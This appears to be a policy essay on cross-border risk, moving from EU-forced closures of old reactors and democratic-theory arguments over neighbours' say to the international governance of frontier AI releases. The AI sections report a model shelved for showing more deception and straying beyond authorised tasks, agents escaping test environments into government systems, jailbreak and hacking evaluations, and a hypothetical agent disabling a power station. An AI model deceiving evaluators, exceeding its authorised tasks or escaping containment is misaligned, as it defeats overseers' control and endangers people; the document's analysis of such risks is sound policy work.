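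The candidates could bargain over dates. Slovakia offered to close Bohunice V1 between 2008 and 2012, at the end of its design life, but NEI Magazine reports that the Commission wanted a date between 2003 and 2008. Its chief negotiator called the plant's closure the only remaining obstacle to opening accession talks. Bulgaria wanted to keep Kozloduy 3 and 4 running until sometime between 2008 and 2010. The EU's enlargement commissioner set 2006 and said the date was not negotiable, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Kozloduy must close*.

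### Aid and resentment

The European Commission (2011) acknowledged that early closure was an "exceptional financial burden", out of proportion to the three countries' economic strength, and described the aid as an act of solidarity. The EU had committed about €2.85 billion up to 2013 and later added almost €1 billion for 2014 to 2020. Much of the money went to dismantling, which the operators would eventually have had to finance themselves, but early closure had taken away the years in which they would have saved for it.

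The candidates considered this far too little. *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4*, from the Bulgarian state news agency BTA, gives an estimate of more than €8 billion for the country's losses, compared with €550 million in EU aid for 2000 to 2009, or about 7% of that amount. The estimate is less certain than the aid figure because it depends on how long the reactors would otherwise have run and on the value of their electricity. Bulgaria still suffered a real loss, because Units 3 and 4 had produced about 12% of its electricity, and coal plants, which also harm people's health, had to replace much of it.

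Bulgarians also disputed the safety judgement. The operator had improved units 3 and 4 considerably, and an IAEA mission in 2002 found them comparable with plants of similar age elsewhere. Slovakia completed a major reconstruction of Bohunice V1 in 2000, a year after promising to close it. In Lithuania, which got about 70% of its electricity from Ignalina, almost nine in ten voters in an October 2008 referendum voted to keep the plant open longer. Turnout was just under half, so the result was invalid, and the government closed the second reactor on time.

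### Why Temelín stayed open

Austria pressed for Temelín's closure, but the Commission never put the plant in the same category as the VVER-440/230 reactors. Temelín's VVER-1000 reactors have a containment, and the faults on Austria's list concerned particular pipes, valves and analyses that ČEZ could improve. Adding a full containment to an operating VVER-440/230 would have meant rebuilding much of the plant.

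A reactor's age affects how much it is reasonable to spend on upgrading it. Ignoring interest, a €400 million upgrade costs €10 million a year at a new plant with 40 years left to run, but €50 million a year at an old one with eight. The same improvement could therefore be worthwhile at Temelín but not at Bohunice V1, even if it reduced the risk equally at both.

The EU chose which reactors had to close by their design, not by their distance from a worried neighbour. World Nuclear News' *EU accession brings early reactor closures* (2007) reports that the newer V2 reactors at Bohunice, next to V1, stayed in operation after extensive modernisation. At Kozloduy, Bulgaria kept units 5 and 6, which are VVER-1000s like Temelín's. Austria could have used its vote on Slovak membership to oppose any of the Bohunice reactors, but it could win the other members' support only for closing V1.

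### Bargaining power, payment and law

A comparison with reactors that stayed open helps to separate the possible causes.

| Reactors | Foreign safety judgement | Hold over the host state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Bohunice V1, Kozloduy 1 to 4 | Beyond reasonable upgrade | EU membership | Closed, with aid |
| Temelín, Bohunice V2, Kozloduy 5 and 6 | Upgradable | EU membership | Kept running |
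| Kola 1 and 2, Russia | Same design as Bohunice V1 | None comparable | Kept running |
| Barsebäck | No fault that set it apart from similar Swedish reactors | Diplomatic pressure only | Closed under a Swedish law, with compensation |

Old age and poor design were not enough to close a reactor. In 1995 the US Department of Energy listed Ignalina, Kozloduy, Chernobyl and Kola as the most dangerous plants in the region, according to European Sources Online. Kola is in Russia, which was not applying to join the EU, and its two oldest reactors were still running in the mid-2020s.

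Money alone did not persuade Bulgaria to close its reactors. In 1993 it accepted a grant of about €24 million from a western fund and agreed to close Kozloduy's four oldest reactors once it had replacement power, but it kept them running until its accession to the EU was at stake. Van Oudenaren's *Nuclear Reactor Safety in Central and Eastern Europe, 1991-2001* treats the period as a lesson in the limits of conditionality, or tying aid and other benefits to promised reforms. Ukraine closed Chernobyl's last reactor in December 2000 in return for western aid, without an offer of EU membership, but this is only a partial exception because no other plant had Chernobyl's history.

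The EU's bargaining power brought the closures at Bohunice and Kozloduy 3 and 4 forward by only about two to four years if the candidates' own timetables were sincere. But Slovakia and Bulgaria proposed those dates under pressure, and Kola's record suggests that they might have run the reactors for decades longer. Bargaining power closed these plants when most EU members shared the objector's view of the design and aid made closure easier to accept, so the cases don't show that it would work under other conditions. Barsebäck closed without such leverage because the host state wanted a phase-out for its own reasons.

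Legal rights also mattered more than the contrast with Austria's lawsuits suggests. *The Superphénix Fast Breeder Nuclear Reactor* (Le Renard, 2018) describes protests and lawsuits from both sides of the border against Superphénix, a French experimental reactor near Geneva. In February 1997 France's highest administrative court annulled the reactor's operating permit in a case brought partly by the Geneva branch of the environmental group WWF. The reactor was already idle. A new French government that included the Greens could have issued another permit, but decided that year to close the reactor for good, citing its cost.

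The accession treaties required Lithuania and Slovakia to close four reactors between them by fixed dates. This obligation remained binding after the two countries joined the EU, when nobody could threaten to keep them out. In January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas, the Slovak government decided to restart the Bohunice V1 reactor it had shut days earlier. The Commission warned that this would break the accession treaty, Austria protested, and Slovakia did not restart the reactor before the gas returned. Austria had no comparable treaty obligation to invoke over Temelín, because the other members had refused to put the plant's safety commitments into a binding protocol.

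## Arguments for and against giving neighbours a say

The closures at Barsebäck, Ignalina, Bohunice and Kozloduy depended on Swedish politics and the EU's bargaining power, so they don't settle whether a host state owes its neighbours a say. Political philosophers treat this as a case of the boundary problem, the question of who belongs in the group that makes a democratic decision. The group cannot decide its own membership by voting, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

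### The all-affected and all-subjected principles

Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues for the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin thinks that a shared territory or history matters only because it usually makes people's interests interdependent. He also points out that a law can affect people it does not bind. For example, a fishing quota binds only domestic fishermen but also affects foreign ones.

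The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a state's laws bind or whom the state can force to obey. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, defends it on grounds of personal autonomy. A government that makes and enforces rules over much of a person's life could dominate that person, and a vote gives some protection against this.

The two principles lead to different conclusions about a reactor near a border. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius uses Barsebäck as his example. Swedes controlled the plant's location, maintenance rules and closure through their parliament, while Danes could lobby but had hardly any democratic influence. Swedish reactor maintenance rules did not bind anyone in Copenhagen, so the all-subjected principle gives Danes no say. In an earlier draft, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004),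 Arrhenius concludes that this principle is too narrow, because Danes could justifiably want a say.

He also imagines that the US government can test a nuclear bomb over Nevada, where the fallout would kill only Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where it would kill only Mexicans, and that American voters choose the border. Nothing is wrong with this procedure on the view that territory alone determines who may vote. The example is effective against that view, but a reactor is a milder case because the host's own citizens normally live closest to it.

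Supporters of the all-subjected principle hope that it keeps the electorate close to its present size. Arrhenius doubts this, since anyone in the world would be liable to prosecution if they went to South Africa and broke the law there. Miller replies that this hypothetical liability does not shape a person's life. His reply is convincing for a farmer in Upper Austria, who would have to obey Czech traffic law on a trip to Prague but does not thereby gain a stronger claim to a say over Temelín. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, rejects the principle whether subjection means being legally bound or being coerced.

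The all-affected principle, by contrast, includes too many people. Whom a decision affects depends partly on what is decided. If ČEZ builds another reactor at Temelín, Upper Austrians face an additional risk, and if it does not, Czech customers may pay more for electricity. Giving votes only to those affected by the actual outcome would therefore require knowing the outcome before choosing the voters. Goodin would instead include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts that this ideally gives everyone in the world a vote on everything. Upper Austrians would then have the same vote on Temelín as adults everywhere else.

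Goodin considers it harmless to give unaffected people a vote, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that people also vote out of prejudice or mistaken ideas of their interests. He imagines 1,000 affected people voting alongside a million unaffected ones.

Even random votes would not reliably cancel out in his example. If a million people voted at random, the gap between yes and no votes would typically be about 1,000 (the square root of a million), as large as the whole affected group. If all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, the random voters would still outvote them about one time in six.

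Arrhenius suggests giving people influence in proportion to their stake. The villages around the Temelín nuclear plant would have the most influence over it, Upper Austria less and Brazil almost none. Lagerspetz points out that similar reasoning once justified giving richer taxpayers up to 100 votes each in Swedish and Finnish local elections. Somebody would also have to measure each group's stake in a reactor, which depends on accident estimates that host and neighbour dispute. For Hinkley Point C, Britain used its own estimate to decide that people abroad need not be consulted.

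### Being affected without having a vote

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a well-known counterexample to the all-affected principle. A woman's choice of husband may deeply affect several suitors, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Miller adds that job candidates do not sit on the selection committee, and that employees of firms bidding for a government contract do not help award it.

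Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* (2024) that the fact that a decision affects someone usually bears on how it should be made rather than who should make it. A woman choosing among suitors, for example, should be sensitive to their feelings, but the choice remains hers.

These examples show that the principle fails as a general rule, but they are weak analogies for a reactor. A farmer whose land is contaminated loses the safe use of his own property, whereas the rejected suitor had no right to what he lost. The neighbour's claim is therefore stronger when based on protection from harm than on a general right to vote on whatever affects one's interests.

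Miller discusses a reactor near a border, a popular example in this debate, and concludes that outsiders can demand due consideration of their interests. Sometimes they can also demand consultation, and in still fewer cases a place among those who decide. Lagerspetz similarly accepts that a decision that significantly affects someone's life gives that person a presumptive right to be heard, which can include rights to information, appeal or reconsideration. He thinks equal votes need a further justification, which he finds in shared citizenship.

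A vote might also do less for neighbours than they expect. Upper Austria has about 1.5 million inhabitants and the Czech Republic about 10.9 million. If both voted together on Temelín, Upper Austrians would make up roughly 12% of the electorate and could change the result only if Czechs were fairly evenly divided. If they were outvoted, they would still have the risk imposed on them, even though they had taken part in the decision.

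### Imposing risk without consent

Nozick, who held that people have rights that others may not violate, also asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive past a pedestrian or light a stove in a block of flats. Otherwise, the theory needs a threshold, and Nozick found no principled way to derive one from natural rights. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* reports that nobody has proposed a credible way since, and adds that a fixed threshold would be implausible anyway because it would ignore the benefits of the risky activity.

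Nozick distinguished three ways to treat a risky activity. Society can prohibit it, allow it if the person responsible compensates those who are harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Nuclear liability law mostly follows the second approach, but caps the compensation. Under the third, ČEZ would owe Upper Austrians compensation every year, even if no accident happened.

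In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the person exposed to a risk rather than from a risk threshold. He argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, one that holds unless there is sufficient reason to override it. The right must have exceptions because social life would be impossible without them. Hansson allows exposure if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

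Road traffic can meet this condition. A pedestrian faces danger from other people's cars but may also drive, take a bus and receive goods by lorry, under rules that apply to everyone. The system has to benefit the pedestrian too and share risks and benefits fairly. It is not enough for drivers to gain more in total than pedestrians lose.

If the "system" is a single reactor, the test is not met for a neighbour who receives no benefit from it. Lithuania is the clearest case, because it refuses electricity from Ostrovets, pays for iodine tablets and had no effective say in choosing the site. Danes received some of Barsebäck's electricity, but it is not obvious that they received a fair share of the benefits. Austria falls between the two, since it trades electricity with the Czech Republic but has rejected nuclear power for itself.

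The result changes if the system includes all the risks that European states impose on one another. Austria's dams on the Danube, for example, create some danger for people downstream, and Austrians benefit from industries abroad that could poison shared rivers. A host could argue that reactors are part of a fair exchange, but it would have to show that the exchange is fair to the people exposed, because almost any risk becomes acceptable if the system is defined broadly enough. A plant that fails Hansson's test doesn't have to close, since the host could try to meet the condition by sharing benefits or control.

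Disagreement about the size of the risk makes it harder to decide whether neighbours should have a say. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose the host calculates one large release in a million reactor-years, and a neighbour sees a 5% chance that the analysis missed something and the true frequency is 1 in 10,000. The neighbour's overall estimate is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.0001, or about six in a million, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the possibility of error. The neighbour can consider the host's calculation competent and still reasonably expect a much higher risk.

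### Benvenisti's case for a hearing

Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer, argues that governments have a duty to consider the effects of their policies abroad, though this duty stops short of giving those affected a vote. *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2013) compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate, separated from others by rivers or deserts, and states today to the owners of flats in a crowded building. On his view, governments hold their powers in trust for humanity as well as for their own citizens. His 2011 draft holds that they therefore have this duty even where no treaty requires it.

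Under trusteeship as Benvenisti describes it, a government planning a reactor would hear the foreigners it might harm, weigh their interests and account to them for its choice, though it could still give priority to its own citizens. His summary in Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013) says that participation and accountability are valuable in themselves and also lead to better-informed and more equal outcomes. One worry is that powerful states might use "humanity" as an excuse to intervene abroad. Benvenisti replies that trusteeship gives foreigners a voice in the host state's decision but gives their governments no right to interfere.

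McCrudden (2013), also in the *AJIL Symposium*, notes that one can consider this argument in the abstract or test it on cases. The argument fits Hinkley Point C well. An early hearing would have cost Britain little compared with the plant, and people in Ireland might have raised questions that British officials had not considered. The argument fits Ostrovets less well, because Belarus eventually offered talks but treated the choice of site as settled. A hearing has value only if the host can still change its decision, and no procedure can guarantee that it is willing to.

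The idea has gained some legal support. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, on Benvenisti's research project, concludes that states already have legal duties towards outsiders. The Espoo Convention is one example. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, finds further support in the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion, which used the phrase "trustees of humanity". The Court used it about fairness between generations, though, so applying it to living neighbours is Benvenisti's argument and not yet a ruling.

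### Self-government, mutual exposure and emissions

Self-government is the most serious objection to giving neighbours more than a hearing. Czech citizens pay for the Czech energy system, obey its laws, live closest to its reactors and have to cope with any power shortages. If foreigners could outvote them, Czechs would bear the consequences of a policy they had not chosen. Lagerspetz notes that the ideal behind the all-affected principle is self-rule, and that including people with little at stake can violate that ideal as badly as excluding people who are affected. Miller adds that a democracy needs a fairly stable membership to make coherent decisions over time.

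The principle that affected neighbours deserve a say would also apply to decisions against nuclear power. Germany's closure of its last reactors in 2023 affected electricity prices and emissions in other countries. If Austrians deserve a vote on building a Czech reactor, Czechs have a similar claim to vote on closing a German one. By the same reasoning, Czechs arguably deserved a vote in Austria's 1978 referendum on nuclear power, though few opponents of the Czech plant at Temelín would accept either claim.

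However, neighbouring states govern themselves too. Austrians voted against running a nuclear plant, but that vote protects them only from Austrian reactors. The host country's national majority also does not represent everyone near the plant. In 2016, DW reports, Belgian communities joined German, Dutch and Luxembourg ones in petitioning the European Parliament about the Tihange 2 reactor, and complained that only the host country could decide to close it. The EU did not agree that a shutdown was justified. Self-government is a good reason to leave the final decision with the host, but not to refuse to hear or answer people across the border.

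Another objection is that states expose one another to risk. France and Belgium each run reactors that could contaminate the other, and both might prefer this to needing the other's permission. Kirchner made an exception for such cases in his argument for co-decision. The objection is strongest for states with similar plants and standards. It does not apply to a host whose neighbour has no reactors, and it does not show that the shared risk is low enough, since two careless states can endanger each other equally.

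Reactors also benefit neighbouring countries. Temelín's two units generate about 15 million megawatt-hours a year. Replacing that output with coal power, at 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, would add about 14 million tonnes of emissions a year, equal to roughly a fifth of Austria's greenhouse gas emissions. Austrians would suffer some of the climate damage and breathe some of the smoke. This harm is certain and continuous, whereas a major reactor accident is very unlikely, so a neighbour that blocks a reactor may leave its own citizens worse off.

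How much weight this deserves depends on what would replace the reactor. If the alternative is wind power and storage, most of the benefit disappears. Everyone in the world shares the climate benefit, while an accident could ruin particular farms. A utilitarian would weigh the total benefit against the total harm. Hansson's test requires that the people exposed to the risk of an accident also benefit overall, and for many of them, avoiding coal smoke might be enough.

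### The arithmetic of vetoes

Giving neighbours a veto can make a plant unlikely to be approved even if every government acts in good faith and is fairly favourable to it. Suppose nine states must agree and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all nine agree is 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

| Chance that each state refuses | 1 state | 3 states | 9 states | 20 states |
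|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 63% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 39% | 12% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 13% | 1% |

The four right-hand columns show the percentage chance that every state agrees. Twenty is a realistic number of states, because more than twenty countries have territory within 1,000 kilometres (the distance from Chernobyl to Vienna) of Temelín.

Governments do not really decide independently. If they all relied on the same expert report, they would tend to agree or refuse together, and the chance of unanimous consent could approach the 80% chance that a single state consents. The host could also improve the odds by offering safety measures or money to a reluctant neighbour, but a veto gives each government a reason to hold out for more than the others received. If one of the nine is Austria, the chance of unanimity is close to zero.

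A rule that stops a plant only if at least three of the nine states object would be much easier to work with. If each state had the same 20% chance of refusing, the plant would go ahead about 74% of the time. But the state with the most to lose could easily be the only one to object. Lithuania might object to Ostrovets while eight more distant states saw no reason to. The rule could give extra weight to the nearest states, but that would come close to giving them the veto the rule was meant to avoid.

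Vetoes also favour existing power plants. A neighbour that blocks a new reactor may prolong the life of an old reactor or a coal plant, neither of which it can veto. Every energy system imposes some risk on somebody, so this bias can't be defended on the grounds that doing nothing is safe.

### Reasons, standards, review and compensation

Requiring the host state to give its neighbours reasons answers the objections about self-government and vetoes, because the host still makes the decision and can explain it to twenty states as well as to one. This works best early, before the host has committed itself. In *Enhancing transboundary consultation in the context of nuclear power development*, Cheong and Nivedita S. (2022) examine how South-East Asian states could consult one another when a country decides whether to start a nuclear programme and again when it chooses a site. They expect consultation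 to build confidence among neighbours exposed to the risk. However, a neighbour that argued against the risk could still have to live with it.

Joint safety standards give neighbours power over the level of risk without a vote on each plant. If nine neighbours each had a veto over twenty planned reactors, 180 consents would be needed, whereas a joint standard needs only one negotiation. The host's citizens take part in that negotiation through their government, so a joint standard respects self-government better than a foreign veto does. It also makes states' exposure to each other's risks fairer, because each state accepts the limit it imposes on the others.

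Goodin's chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) goes further and proposes a higher tier of government, limited to matters with cross-border effects, in which everyone affected would elect representatives. He wants that tier to handle many subjects, so that people with little at stake in one have more at stake in another and equal votes are fair overall. A body that dealt only with reactors would lack this balance. States with reactors could outvote Austria in either arrangement, so a joint standard might be no stricter than their own.

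Independent review would help where host and neighbour distrust each other's motives. The Council of Europe's *Nuclear safety and local/regional democracy* records a conference's call for a neutral European procedure, fully independent of energy producers, to monitor the safety of all nuclear installations. It also supports bilateral commissions, provided that local or regional committees monitor whether safety measures are carried out. Outside reviewers could test the calculations that Hansson's non-experts have reason to doubt, but they could not settle whether a correctly calculated risk is worth taking for someone who gains nothing from it, because that is not a technical question.

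Compensation addresses this last point most directly. Goodin argued in a 2007 article that if a world electorate is impossible, international law could at least require compensation for those whose interests a decision harms. A reactor worth building despite the harm abroad could then go ahead, which also meets the objection about emissions.

Paying neighbours for the risk in advance would achieve little. If a large release caused €50 billion of damage in Upper Austria, and each of Temelín's two reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of such a release each year, the expected loss would be €100,000 a year, or about seven cents per inhabitant. If the true frequency were a hundred times higher, the fair payment would be about seven euros per inhabitant. Neither sum would persuade many people who fear losing their home, and a government that opposes nuclear power on principle would probably refuse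 the money.

Full liability after an accident would mean more than a say in licensing. The Czech liability cap would cover less than 1% of a €50 billion loss. Without a cap, and with guaranteed funds to pay claims, the host would have to count damage in Austria as a cost of its own decision. The price of insurance would also test the official estimate of one accident in a million years, since an insurer that accepted the estimate should charge little. Insurers might still charge far more, because one accident could bankrupt them, so in practice the host state would have to guarantee most of the sum.

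## Decisions to release frontier AI models

Governments have begun to dispute the release of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), another risk that one country accepts and others share. American and Chinese companies develop most of these models, but people almost anywhere can use them, including to attack computers in other countries. Much as a nuclear regulator does, a company that releases a model judges that the danger remaining after its safeguards is low enough. No treaty requires the company's home state to notify or consult other governments before the release.

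### The developer's own threshold

In late 2026, the developer usually decides for itself whether the risk of releasing a model is acceptable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and describe when they would halt deployment, for example if a capability emerged before they had adequate safeguards.

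At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. They also agreed to set their thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, but the text does not mention foreign governments.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, followed its own policy with GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the company limited the model's release because, under the right conditions, it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. OpenAI also trained it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that success on hard hacking challenges had risen from 17% to 39%, though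 neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

This evidence resembles part of a reactor's safety case. But ONR can refuse a licence if the safety case is inadequate, while no American regulator had a statutory power to reject OpenAI's case.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, about a month before its planned release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed safety was the reason. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had shown more deception in tests and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company's internal standards can therefore stop a nearly finished product, but the company wrote those standards and can change them.

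### What American, Chinese and EU law require

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

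In practice the administration has had more influence than that. Also in June, the Commerce Department required export licences for two groups of models from Anthropic, another American developer, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). In July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models, and that OpenAI had restricted access to GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not give approvals for releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

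Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the administration's arrangement for frontier AI models a de facto licensing system. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By contrast, applicants for a British reactor licence can read the principles that inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation apply.

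The system was still changing in December. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines under a non-binding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't require them to get a licence.

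China's 2023 rules require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment focuses on forbidden content, and the rules do not apply to services offered only abroad, so they do little to protect foreigners from attacks that use a Chinese model.

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. It imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to the model for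 its own evaluation, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act covers systemic risks to the EU, so it leaves out harm that falls only on other countries, much as ONR's guide left foreign deaths out of its target for large accidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the definition of a serious incident, which includes deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, dates from before the EU added rules on models to the draft law. A near miss would probably not meet this definition, although nuclear operators routinely learn from near misses.

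### How British testers get access

On 1 December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a test of two OpenAI models. Both models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run, although the testers had not planted a route in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

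The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra starting access. The institute also tested them with their hacking safeguards disabled. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but not of how often a customer could get them to do it.

The institute had no legal right to this access, which goes beyond what ordinary customers get. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) adds in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or that anyone will act if the company and the public testers disagree about safety.

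This position's weakness became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations but not to the institute. A US official explained that the developers were "American companies" and that the government wanted to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

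The administration reversed the request after 17 days. Unlike Ireland over Hinkley Point C, Britain had been receiving more technical information than any treaty required, but the United States could interrupt that access with a single request. Even with full access, the institute could only have reported a danger, because Britain has no power to halt a deployment in the United States.

### What refusing market access can do

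A state with a large market has more influence over foreign AI developers through that market than through a testing agreement. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and a way for users to object to the use of their data. A company that wants European customers has a similar reason to comply with the AI Act, and it may apply the same safeguards everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions.

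Excluding a model from a market works best when the dangerous use is also the use the company sells there. It does little to prevent attacks from elsewhere. If the EU excluded a model, a criminal in a third country could still use it to break into a hospital in Vienna. The exclusion might also deprive the hospital's security staff of a tool for finding the weakness first. Lithuania had a similar problem with the Ostrovets nuclear plant, because it could refuse the plant's electricity but remained exposed to an accident.

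States can also prepare for the harm. In October, the British government announced protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). After the test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Better defences work against attackers in any country, but the potential victims pay for them, as they did for Lithuania's iodine tablets.

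### Open weights as irreversible release

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor users, close accounts and withdraw the model. It gives up that control if it publishes the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with suitable computers run the model. Users can then remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. In the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for its predecessor, K3 (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1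 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

Moonshot's precaution raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model solved nearly two and a half times as many tasks as K3, and no foreign government had a legal right to comment on whether that was acceptable.

In Moonshot's defence, its test gave 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek. If attackers could already use that model, K3.1 Pro added little to the danger in this respect. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but if each developer compares its model only with the most dangerous one already available, the overall risk can keep rising without anyone having decided to accept it.

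Restricting market access does little to control a model once its weights are public. Italy restricted DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but the company had already published the weights of its R1 model, and people could run copies that sent no data to DeepSeek. The EU can fine a developer that does business there and regulate European companies that build products on the weights, but it cannot recall the copies on private computers, inside or outside the EU.

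### Whether the no-harm rule reaches AI

Without a treaty on AI, a foreign government might rely on the customary no-harm rule. The International Law Commission's articles of 2001 are a doubtful basis, because they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". Three examples show where the difficulty lies:

- An AI agent disables a foreign power station without instructions from anyone. The damage is physical and no later human decision causes it, but it travels through computer commands, which the Commission hardly had in mind. The Commons committee reports that agents have already escaped test environments and accessed government systems, so the example is not far-fetched.
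- A criminal uses a model to attack the same power station. The harm depends on the criminal's choice, much like the wartime use of stockpiled weapons, which the Commission excluded.
- A model makes translators in another country unemployed. This is economic harm and falls outside the articles on almost any reading.

An older rule is broader because it isn't limited to harm through natural processes. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The Court held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British destroyers, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning.

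The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by an international group of legal experts, applies the duty of due diligence to cyber operations, but governments disagree about whether it binds them there. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that it does. Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace. It now has a reason to reconsider, because it is itself exposed to American and Chinese models.

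Even if the duty applies, it fits hosted models better than open weights. The US government could have a duty to act if it knows that an attacker is using a model on American servers. If the attacker runs Moonshot's weights on a computer in a third country, Chinese territory plays no part in the attack. The victim's government would have to argue that China should have restrained Moonshot from publishing the weights.

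The 2025 climate opinion gives that argument some support. The Court said that granting licences for fossil fuel exploration can put a state in breach, although much of the harm occurs only when other people burn the fuel. But the Court was interpreting duties to protect the environment, which are backed by several climate treaties and decades of research. Applying the same reasoning to software would be a considerable further step.

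Proving a lack of care would also be difficult, because due diligence depends partly on accepted international standards, and few exist for AI. But published tests can help a claimant. After the AISI report, the US government could hardly deny knowing that these models can break into computer networks when their safeguards fail.

### Notification, certification and the United Nations

A notification treaty could require the home state to send other governments a summary of the model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and the planned form of release, and to give them a short period for questions. Government testing institutes could do much of the work, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes similar to AISI in ten other countries. They also suggest that AISI could act as an honest broker on technical subjects such as verification, because it belongs to neither AI superpower. The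 Commons committee has invited evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety.

Detailed notification is itself dangerous, because a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, and foreign intelligence services would want to read it. Such reports might therefore have to go only to a small group of trusted testers, which would leave out many of the states at risk.

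In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify states whose regulation of AI met agreed standards, rather than examine every model. Member states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states and would not supply those states with inputs such as specialised chips. This would avoid a separate negotiation over each release, but the sanctions would have little effect unless the United States or China joined, and customs checks cannot stop people from downloading AI from uncertified states.

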